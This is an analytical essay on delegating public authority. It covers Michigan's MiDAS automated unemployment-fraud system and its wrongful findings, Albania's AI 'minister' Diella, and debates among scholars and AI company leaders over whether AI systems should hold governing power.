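Gabriel, Klein and Pessoa found that a 1 percent cut in a region's public spending raised the vote share of extreme parties by about 3 percentage points. Turnout fell, and votes spread over more parties. In *Austerity benefits the extremes*, they add that recessions caused by austerity do more political damage than other recessions. The regional evidence is causal as long as the regions most exposed to national cuts were not already drifting towards extreme parties for other reasons. The 3-point estimate can't hold for very deep cuts, since a 30 percent cut would imply a 90-point gain.

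Baccini and Thomas Sattler found a more limited effect in European elections since the 1990s. Austerity raised support for populist parties in regions with many low-skilled, manufacturing or routine jobs, but had little effect elsewhere. The two results are consistent if most of the average effect comes from these vulnerable regions.

There are few studies of trust or turnout after local takeovers. School takeovers in majority-Black communities have reduced the number of Black officials, partly because a takeover automatically displaces an elected board that Black voters had chosen. Houston's bond vote, a single case, suggests that distrust of managers can block their plans.

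Radical parties surged in Greece in 2012. The European studies cover cuts in general, most of which elected governments chose, so a Greek government that made equally deep cuts without a troika would probably also have lost many votes to radical parties. Separating the effect of losing control from the effect of losing income would require comparing similar cuts made by elected governments and under outside control, which neither study does.

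## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud system, 2013 to 2015

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software instead of staff to decide whether people who had claimed unemployment benefits had committed fraud. The agency never had an emergency manager. It was under an elected governor, Rick Snyder, and the legislature kept its usual powers over it. The software, MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), followed fixed if-then rules and, unlike the AI systems in current proposals, did not learn from data. The agency later reversed about 70 percent of the fraud findings that people had not appealed.

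### Why the agency automated

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was already in trouble when it bought the MiDAS software. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that state unemployment had peaked at 15.3 percent and that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion by 2010. State auditors had found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. It also ran on a 30-year-old mainframe. Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) reports that officials defended MiDAS that year, saying it saved money, sped up claims and rooted out fraud.

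A consulting firm advising the agency, CSG Government Solutions, also wanted more findings of fraud. It recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture" in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the punishment too harsh. Under Michigan law, fraud means that a claimant deliberately misled the agency, so a clerk who is unsure about that should hesitate, though some of the staff's hesitation may have been laxity. In 2014, the software's first full year, the agency recorded over 26,000 fraud cases, more than five times the yearly average.

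### How the software found fraud

The fullest account of the process is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from a lawsuit by five claimants. MiDAS compared what claimants told the agency with what their employers reported. Employers report wages by quarter, and many did not say which weeks the wages covered. In those cases, MiDAS divided the total equally over the quarter's 13 weeks.

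Suppose a woman collects benefits for eight weeks, then finds a job and earns $6,500 in the last five weeks of the quarter. MiDAS would treat her as having earned $500 in every week, including the eight when she had no work, and flag her for possible fraud.

The software then sent her a questionnaire. It asked whether she had intentionally given false information, and offered eight possible answers for why she had believed she was entitled to benefits. If she ticked "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed or reported for her, MiDAS found intentional fraud even if she had denied any intent.

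Many people never saw the questions. Claimants who had chosen paperless contact got an email telling them to check their online account, with no mention of fraud. MiDAS also searched six years of old claims, so some of the people accused had stopped using their accounts or had moved. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. If they didn't, the software classified them as having knowingly deceived the agency. The US Department of Labor found that most of the automated fraud findings it reviewed resulted from unanswered questions.

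MiDAS then issued the findings and added a penalty of twice the overpayment, or four times if the overpayment was $500 or more, plus interest of 1 percent a month. A claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, the software sent demands for payment and intercepted state and federal tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages.

### Khadija Cole's debt

Khadija Cole, one of the five who sued, collected benefits from March to June 2014. On 12 February 2015 MiDAS posted a questionnaire about unreported wages to her account and emailed her to check it. She did not reply, and two weeks later the agency found that she had committed fraud.

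The agency's notice listed Cole's earnings as exactly $733.45 in each of the 13 weeks from 5 April to 28 June. Cole argued that MiDAS had divided her quarterly pay by 13, although a salaried worker can also earn the same amount every week. MiDAS calculated that she had been overpaid $362 a week, or $4,706, and added a fraud penalty of four times that, $18,824, for a total of $23,530. For an honest mistake, she would have owed only the $4,706. An earlier finding about one week's vacation pay brought the total to $24,296.

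Cole testified that she never saw any of the messages and first learned of the debt from a mailed bill around the summer of 2016. The agency's records show that someone had often logged into her account, both before the first questionnaire and after the last finding. She filed for bankruptcy that October. In March 2017, while the agency was reviewing findings like hers, she signed a settlement in which she admitted fraud. She may have under-reported her pay, perhaps on purpose. But MiDAS could not judge a claimant's intent, and it had found her guilty because she did not answer.

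### What the published error rates cover

News reports often mix up different groups when they say that MiDAS accused 40,000 people with an error rate of 93 percent, or that a review of 62,784 cases reversed 85 percent of them. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the agency's final results, and *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017) gives the count behind the 93 percent.

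| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, of cases decided by computer (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review, cases decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review, cases that the computer passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final review, all cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The 85 percent therefore applies only to the 40,195 cases that the computer decided. It is lower than the first review's 93 percent, probably because the agency later counted more cases as decided by computer. The state auditor's separate figure of 92 percent is the share of appealed fraud findings that judges did not uphold.

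The figure of 40,000 people comes from early 2017, when the agency estimated that about 50,000 cases of all kinds affected about 40,000 residents. Its final count was 49,910 people, including those who had appealed, with about 67,700 cases. At that ratio, the 40,195 cases decided by computer probably involved about 30,000 people. The federal court's figure of 67,740 "individuals" is probably also a count of cases, since it almost exactly matches the number of cases.

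Claimants could still owe money after a reversal. The agency said that in most reversed cases people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. Its reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire, which must have cleared some people who had cheated. The percentages measure the share of accusations the agency could not support, and that is the more important figure for an agency that was seizing wages.

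### What human review added

Findings that had gone through an investigator held up much better than those made by the computer alone, but the agency still reversed 44 percent of them. Part of the gap arose because staff had usually been in contact with the claimants in their cases, while the computer mostly dealt with people who had not replied. It is therefore impossible to tell from these figures how many errors the investigators caught.

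Investigators also used the same data as the automated system, and often the same rules. Halfway through reviewing the investigators' cases, the agency traced 72 percent of the reversals to averaging quarterly wages, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). An investigator who checks a finding against the same averaged wages will repeat the mistake.

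Human involvement was limited in some cases. An employee swore that she had personally decided the case of Hyon Pak, another of the five plaintiffs, but the log shows that an automatic process closed it about four hours after an employee opened it. She also said that Pak had not answered the agency's questions, although he had answered three of the five questionnaires it sent him.

### The income from penalties

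Michigan's fraud penalties were the highest in the country, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawyer to judge*, and the money went into a fund that the agency controlled. The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016) reported that the fund had grown from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million. The same week the state released the 93 percent figure, the legislature voted to use $10 million of the fund to balance the state budget.

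There is no good evidence that officials designed MiDAS to raise money by accusing innocent people. The fund's growth is measured from two years before the software went live and includes penalties on people who had committed fraud. The income better explains why the errors lasted. A wrongly accused person who paid, or lost a tax refund, added to the fund, while a successful appeal took money out of it. The system treated people who did not respond as guilty, so those least able to object were the easiest to find against. A rising balance looked like success at catching fraud, which was what the agency had bought the software to do.

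### How the findings came undone

Claimants could correct a mistake only if they knew about it. When letters came back as undeliverable, the agency did not mark the addresses as outdated, and MiDAS kept sending letters to them. Only 4,955 cases, about 7 percent of the total, were settled on appeal. The backlog of all appeals exceeded 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Judges were rejecting so many fraud findings that the agency had reason to check the rest, even though people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't.

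Lawyers for the unemployed were the first to notice the pattern. Steve Gray, who ran an unemployment clinic at the University of Michigan's law school, saw a jump in fraud cases when MiDAS started. He called it "robo-fraud" and complained to the US Department of Labor in 2015. His clients were so desperate that the clinic put a suicide hotline number on its website. One bankruptcy lawyer had as many as 30 clients with debts to the agency that year, up from at most one a year before. In April 2015 a group of claimants sued state officials in federal court.

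The agency stopped letting its MiDAS software decide fraud cases in August 2015, when the state auditor was already examining the system. The software had been deciding cases for 22 months, longer than Flint drew its water from the river under Governor Snyder. Snyder and the legislature could have stopped the software's use at any time, but they relied on the agency's account of how well it worked, so keeping elected officials in charge did not speed up the correction.

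The reviews of old cases took longer. In November 2015 the Department of Labor found that the agency had broken federal law, partly by deciding what people intended without involving staff. In 2016 the state auditor gave its most serious rating to the agency's failure to gather evidence and explain its accusations. The agency re-examined the first 22,427 cases only after federal officials and Sander Levin, a Democratic congressman from Michigan, pressed it to. Levin then pressed it to re-examine the rest, and it agreed in January 2017. The next month, a settlement of the federal lawsuit also required the agency to send fraud findings by post and to stop collecting money while an appeal was pending.

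The agency finished in August 2017 and began refunding $20.8 million. The state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people the month before (WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017)). Democrats in the state House objected that the refunds did not cover late fees and court costs, and that some families had lost their homes.

The agency's corrections sometimes failed to reach people. Kristen Mendyk, another of the five plaintiffs, had lost nearly $6,000 in wages and tax refunds. The agency reconsidered her case in October 2016, but its letter to her came back as undeliverable. Six months later she signed a bankruptcy settlement in which she admitted fraud and agreed to pay another $6,793.70.

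### Bauserman's lawsuit and the limits of the courts

The best legal defence of the system is that every claimant could appeal, first to the agency, then to a judge, a state commission and the courts. In June 2023 a federal appeals court relied partly on this when it ruled for two of the agency's supervisors, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The court noted that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices months or years before the agency took any money from them. It found that no earlier ruling had clearly established that those notices were inadequate, but it did not decide whether they were adequate.

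Grant Bauserman's case is strong evidence against that defence. The agency accused him in December 2014 and demanded $19,910. He protested on time, but the hearings office sent his case back to the agency, which seized his tax refund in June 2015 before it looked at his evidence. That September he sued in state court on behalf of everyone in his position. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings against him "null and void", and then returned his money.

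His lawsuit reached the Michigan Supreme Court twice. In 2019 the court ruled that the deadline for suing ran from the day the agency first took someone's property. That allowed Bauserman's claim to proceed but excluded anyone whose money the agency had first taken before 9 March 2015. In July 2022, in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the court ruled 4–3 that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their rights under Michigan's constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a right to sue. The third, Justice Clement, would have kept the lower courts' test and refused damages under it. Because the appeal came before any trial, the court assumed that the claimants' account was true and did not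 decide whether the agency had violated their rights.

The state settled three months later for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Lawyers had identified about 8,100 eligible people, and about 3,200 took part, according to Bridge Michigan. The settlement averaged about $6,250 per participant before legal fees. The participants' lawyer said they would all get back more than they had lost. They made up about 6 percent of the people the agency had accused.

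### What replaced it

The political reaction was milder than in Flint or Greece. Snyder's administration reassigned the agency's director, and Snyder later signed laws meant to prevent a repeat, but the laws gave nothing to the people already harmed. His Democratic successor, Gretchen Whitmer, put Steve Gray in charge of the agency in 2019. Gray resigned the following year, during the pandemic.

MiDAS continued to process claims, but after August 2015 trained staff had to decide every fraud case and contact the claimant or employer if they needed more information. The agency later failed to stop real fraud, paying billions of dollars to fraudsters during the pandemic. An audit in December 2023 found more than $245 million in possibly improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes. Software is well suited to checking claims against death and prison records. The federal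 judge in the five claimants' case accepted that even averaged wages could be a reason to investigate, but the agency had wrongly treated mismatches as proof of fraud.

In April 2023 the agency hired the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS, at a planned cost of $78 million. The new system, MiUI, missed its planned December 2025 launch and opened to employers for tax reporting on 23 February 2026. The agency scheduled the part that handles benefit claims for later in 2026, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *MiUI Unemployment Update* (2026).

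## Giving AI systems public authority: proposals, and how far the cases apply

MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment software, applied rules that people had written, and the governor could have switched it off at any time. Newer AI systems can draft policy, weigh evidence and act without instructions at each step. Some politicians and company leaders now talk about giving these systems much more authority than Michigan gave MiDAS, but governments have done much less than these leaders discuss.

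### Advice, decisions and overrides

Much depends on who makes the final decision. When AI advises, an official decides. When AI decides subject to appeal, its decision stands unless an agency or a judge reverses it, as in Michigan's fraud cases. When AI overrides elected officials, they can object but cannot change the result, like the Flint council under its managers. No government appears to have given an AI system that much power. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites an inventory in which US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as high-impact.

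Advice can turn into decision-making without any change in the law. Until 2019, Poland used software to recommend what help each unemployed person should get. Clerks could reject the recommendations, but they questioned fewer than 1 percent, according to *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*. The recommendations may have been good, or the clerks may have been too busy to question them. A city council loses power to an emergency manager on a known date, whereas clerks can stop checking recommendations without anyone announcing it.

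### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement, the buying of goods and services with public money. The government had introduced it earlier that year as an assistant on its online services portal. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on tenders and make them free of corruption.

Diella got much less legal power than the title of minister suggests. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a human politician still answers to parliament for what the system does.

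The work has moved slowly. In October 2026 the economy minister said that AI would enter public procurement that autumn (Abc News, *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*). In November Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic system (Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*). Under the plan, Diella will collect a bidder's records from more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer have to gather certificates. It will also supervise technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. The government agency's summary adds that humans will still make the decisions, so fourteen months after Diella's appointment the official plan was for AI to advise.

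The software could still have a lot of influence. If it scores bids and officials almost always accept its scores, it will in practice determine who wins, as the Polish software in effect determined who got which help.

The sharpest criticism concerns the people behind the software. 24 Orë's article *OCCRP* reported that the agency that created Diella was under investigation for rigging tenders. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) called the virtual minister a smokescreen for embezzlement. The investigation does not prove that the software is corrupt, but software can keep corrupt officials away from tenders only if those officials don't control it.

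Rama's own figures also make the need for an AI minister less obvious. He said that contracts negotiated without an open competition fell from 31 percent of procedures in 2012, shortly before he took office, to 2.4 percent last year. He also said that 23 percent of Albanian contracts attracted a single bid in 2025, compared with 32.3 percent in the European Union. He chose these figures to defend his record, but if they are right, ordinary reforms had already achieved a good deal before AI played any part.

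### The November 2026 dispute

The argument among AI companies is about much more powerful systems. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by the news site Axios on 25 November 2026, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions. She reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. They reason that once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to use it means that people die. They point to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

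Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview with the *New York Times*, Amodei favoured letting AI make decisions that lives depend on, once society had time to adapt. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using values derived from humans. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

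Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation that machines will take over running society a "silent consensus". He thinks people in the industry share it because they believe it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

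Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), a Newsweek article, reports that Amodei wants AI to stay subject to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected on different grounds in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of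 Democracy* (2026), arguing that nobody voted for the companies' attempt to build machines that replace people.

In public, the company leaders agree that AI should not govern, but they disagree about whose conduct is consistent with that. Amodei's distinction is useful, but the takeovers show where it is hard to apply. Balancing Flint's water fund looked like a task, and Michigan gave it to a person with financial experience, but it included choosing what people drank and how much they paid for it. Driving a car is different because everyone on the road agrees on the goal.

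### Sætra's limited defence

Few scholars have defended rule by AI, and the most careful defence is conditional. In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) starts from three premises. Politics should first settle a society's basic values, and people should judge policies by them. Governments should adopt the policies that best serve those values. In some technical and economic areas, AI is better than people at finding those policies. Sætra concludes that AI should make policy in those areas. He did not think AI could do this in 2020, and accepts that the argument fails if it never can.

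He tests the argument with a thought experiment, the "magical decision box". People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies. Rigorous tests show that these are better than the policies of human experts, but nobody can work out how the box reaches them. He then asks whether five objections are strong enough to stop people from using it:

- **People need to take part in politics to live well.** Sætra replies that they would still debate society's values, which might be easier to join than a debate about tax law.
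- **Government without participation is not legitimate.** He gives much the same answer, and adds that ordinary citizens have little say over most policy now.
- **Machines cannot be moral.** This would also rule out self-driving cars and even brake assistance, so he thinks the real issue is who takes responsibility.
- **Nobody can understand the decisions.** Politicians already rely on experts they cannot follow, and people could judge the box by its results.
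- **Nobody is accountable.** A council of people could supervise the system, or the law could hold its makers responsible.

Sætra also requires a way for people to take back control, and close supervision of the makers, who usually want a profit.

The argument depends on separating values from the means of achieving them, and Sætra accepts that technical questions are also political. Puerto Rico's fiscal plans show how hard the separation is. Because PROMESA does not rank its requirements for a plan, whoever writes one must decide how to weigh pensions against debt repayment. An AI system given the same requirements would have to make that choice too, or hand it back. Legislators could settle it in advance by declaring, say, that a dollar taken from a pensioner counts as much as three dollars taken from a bondholder. They rarely put such numbers into law, partly because the losers would see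 who was responsible. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that no established science determines which goal a system that governs people should optimise.

Judging a black-box AI system by its results also has a practical weakness, because the results can arrive late. The troika kept most of its growth forecasts for nineteen months, and Flint's children drank the water before anyone analysed their blood tests.

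Another philosophical paper, *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, concludes that secrecy or complexity makes rule by algorithm illegitimate only when it leads to violations of what the public is owed. This fits MiDAS well. Claimants needed to receive a clear accusation and have a chance to answer it, but they did not need to read the code.

In a later interview on the podcast Pondering AI (*The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*), Sætra said that every democracy includes some technocracy but that "we should be wary of trying to go all out".

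### Rules for handing over power

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, uses American administrative law, the rules that bind government agencies, to work out what conditions should apply if governments delegate to AI. Congress faces a similar problem when it gives power to agencies that know more than it does and may drift from the purpose it set. Caputo writes about using AI to regulate AI, but the rules he draws on were made for agencies of every kind.

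When Congress gives an agency power, it must also give the agency a principle to follow, and on very important questions it must grant the power explicitly. Agencies must give the reasons they actually had when they made a decision. A judge who cannot tell whether an air-pollution limit is correct can still check whether the agency considered the evidence. People affected by a rule get notice of it and can comment, partly because they know things that the agency does not. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and says that administrative law does not fit every problem with AI.

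Michigan's emergency manager law would do badly by these standards. It gave the manager nearly all of a city's powers at once and did not require the manager to answer residents' objections. LeeAnne Walters had the kind of local knowledge that Caputo wants agencies to hear, and she had to send it to a federal official and a reporter.

Procedures can also slow decisions. In his 2026 article, Caputo describes a federal air-quality standard that took three years to revise, though only one number changed, because the agency had to process 700,000 comments. He thinks AI could help agencies process such records and help courts and the public check the result. Under his proposal, agencies would keep a file on each AI system covering its purpose, testing and versions. An update that in effect changes the rule being applied would need a new public process. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited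 their systems properly.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, distinguishes whether an AI system safely pursues the right goals, which engineers call alignment, from whether the people under its authority accept its right to decide. He argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. His main evidence is social media, which gave people many new ways to speak but still provoked anger over who set the rules.

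Abiri recommends that AI's rules come from institutions a country already treats as authoritative, that officials explain them in forms people recognise, and that anyone affected can get an impartial review. That review should be able to correct the rule as well as the individual result. Michigan's appeals could correct only individual results, so a judge could clear one claimant while the software went on spreading everyone else's wages over 13 weeks.

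### Whether people accept AI decisions

Bertsou and Pastorella found in *Technocratic attitudes* that a majority of people in 19 of 27 EU countries viewed decision-making by experts positively. Support ranged from 20 to 90 percent across countries. The survey data came from 2008, before the euro crisis, so they may be a poor guide to how Greeks felt about experts in 2012. In later research, Bertsou found that people wanted experts to design and carry out policies but not to make the decisions.

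Experiments on AI have found a similar limit. In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, 572 people judged EU decisions made by politicians, by AI, or by both together. They thought that politicians deciding alone gave citizens the most say. They rated joint decisions about as highly as politicians' decisions on the fairness of the process and the quality of the results, but tended to see AI deciding alone as illegitimate. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara found in *Support for AI in Public Administration* that people in Britain and Japan were fairly open to AI in routine administration but less supportive of other uses.

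People's reactions also depend on how researchers describe the AI. In one experiment, descriptions of efficiency gains raised trust in government at first but lowered people's sense of control. Descriptions that emphasized the risks of delegating to AI sharply lowered both. Similarly, most people in Puerto Rico reportedly welcomed a federal board until the cuts began.

Some people may support AI because they dislike the people in office. *Ad Machina*, an experiment on about 2,500 Americans in the summer of 2024, tested the idea that people prefer officials from their own party to AI, but prefer AI to officials from the other party. If that is right, a government could not rely on public support for its AI systems, because many people would change their minds about them if the other party won the next election.

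These studies mostly ask people about arrangements they have never lived under. Khadija Cole, who was billed $24,296, could better judge whether a process was fair.

### Human managers and AI systems compared

None of these authors compares AI with emergency managers, control boards or the troika. Sætra compares it with technocracy in general, Caputo with federal agencies, and Abiri with social media companies, while Amodei compares the question with old arguments about autocracy. Applying lessons from the fiscal takeovers to AI is therefore an inference, and it is stronger on some points than on others.

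**Lawsuits and prosecution.** Unlike a human manager, an AI system cannot go to prison, but no Flint official went to prison either, and Michigan's managers had broad immunity from damages claims. Governments, insurers and contractors paid the settlements over Flint and MiDAS, and people could still sue them if AI made the decisions. The bigger loss would be personal deterrence, because a manager who fears disgrace may hesitate before signing an order, whereas a contractor can treat damages as a business cost.

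**Questions and records.** Flint's task force could not make anyone testify, and no document shows who revived the idea of using the river. An AI system could keep a complete record of what it did. Even MiDAS's logs were useful, because they contradicted an employee's sworn account of Hyon Pak's case. But a log of actions doesn't give the reasons for them, and the reasons a system writes out may not be what actually produced its decision. Caputo hopes researchers will learn to check this by examining models' internal workings, which no one can do with a human manager.

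An AI system may be harder to replace than an appointed manager. Kevyn Orr resigned as Detroit's emergency manager on the day the city's bankruptcy plan took effect, and the city government kept running without him. Michigan stopped MiDAS from deciding fraud cases in 2015 but still relied on it to process unemployment claims more than ten years later, because its replacement was late. If a government lets its experienced staff go once AI does their work, it may have nobody left who can take the work back.

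**Fixed terms.** Human managers' terms have been less fixed than they appear. Michigan's governor could restart the 18-month term by appointing a new manager, and Puerto Rico's board has no end date. Term limits would be harder to enforce for AI systems, since a company may update a model several times a year. Legislators would have to specify whether a new version counts as a new appointee.

An AI system can apply the same test everywhere. That would have been an improvement in Michigan if the plaintiffs who challenged the manager law were right that mostly minority communities got managers while mostly white ones with the same financial scores did not. But a single system also repeats its mistakes everywhere. Suppose 100 clerks decide 400 cases each, and each clerk has a 5 percent chance of misreading a rule. On average, five clerks misread it and get 2,000 of the 40,000 cases wrong, and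 comparing their files with the other clerks' makes the mistake visible. A single system with the same 5 percent chance also averages 2,000 wrong cases, but it has a 95 percent chance of getting none wrong and a 5 percent chance of getting all 40,000 wrong, with no correct cases to compare them with. Once someone finds the error, a single system is easier to correct, provided the agency also reopens the old cases.

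### The best argument that the cases do not transfer

A defender of AI can say that these cases mostly show bad forecasts and bad incentives. The troika assumed a fiscal multiplier of 0.5 when the true figure was probably above 1. Michigan's regulators misread a federal rule, and the state's unemployment agency kept the penalties it imposed. A more capable AI system would forecast better, have no reason to defend an old forecast, and not need votes, fees or a next job. Under such a system, Greece might have had slower cuts and an earlier debt restructuring, and Flint would have treated its water for about $100 a day.

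This argument is strong for Flint. Nobody wanted corroded pipes, the chemistry was well known, and an AI system that checked the treatment plan against the rule could well have caught the mistake. But it could have done that by advising the regulator, without any power over the council, which by March 2015 wanted to stop using the river anyway.

The argument is weaker for incentives. Career incentives did not influence MiDAS, but it still served its buyers' goal of finding more fraud. The people who set an AI system's goals still have budgets to balance or elections to win.

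The case for giving AI systems authority is weakest where the dispute was about who should bear a loss. IMF staff already doubted that Greece could repay, but euro-area governments rejected an early restructuring partly to protect their own banks. A perfect forecast would have made the harm from waiting clearer and might have shamed those governments into acting sooner, but it could not have settled how much French banks should lose to spare Greek pensioners.

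Defenders can reply that AI could help people settle such disputes. Sætra cites WeBuildAI, a project in which participants helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food, which improved efficiency and perceived fairness. But those participants all wanted to get food to people who needed it, whereas Detroit's pensioners and bondholders were competing for the same money. Most pensioners voted for cuts after they had been represented in court and outsiders had promised $816 million. There is no reason to think they would have accepted the same cuts just because a machine had calculated them correctly.
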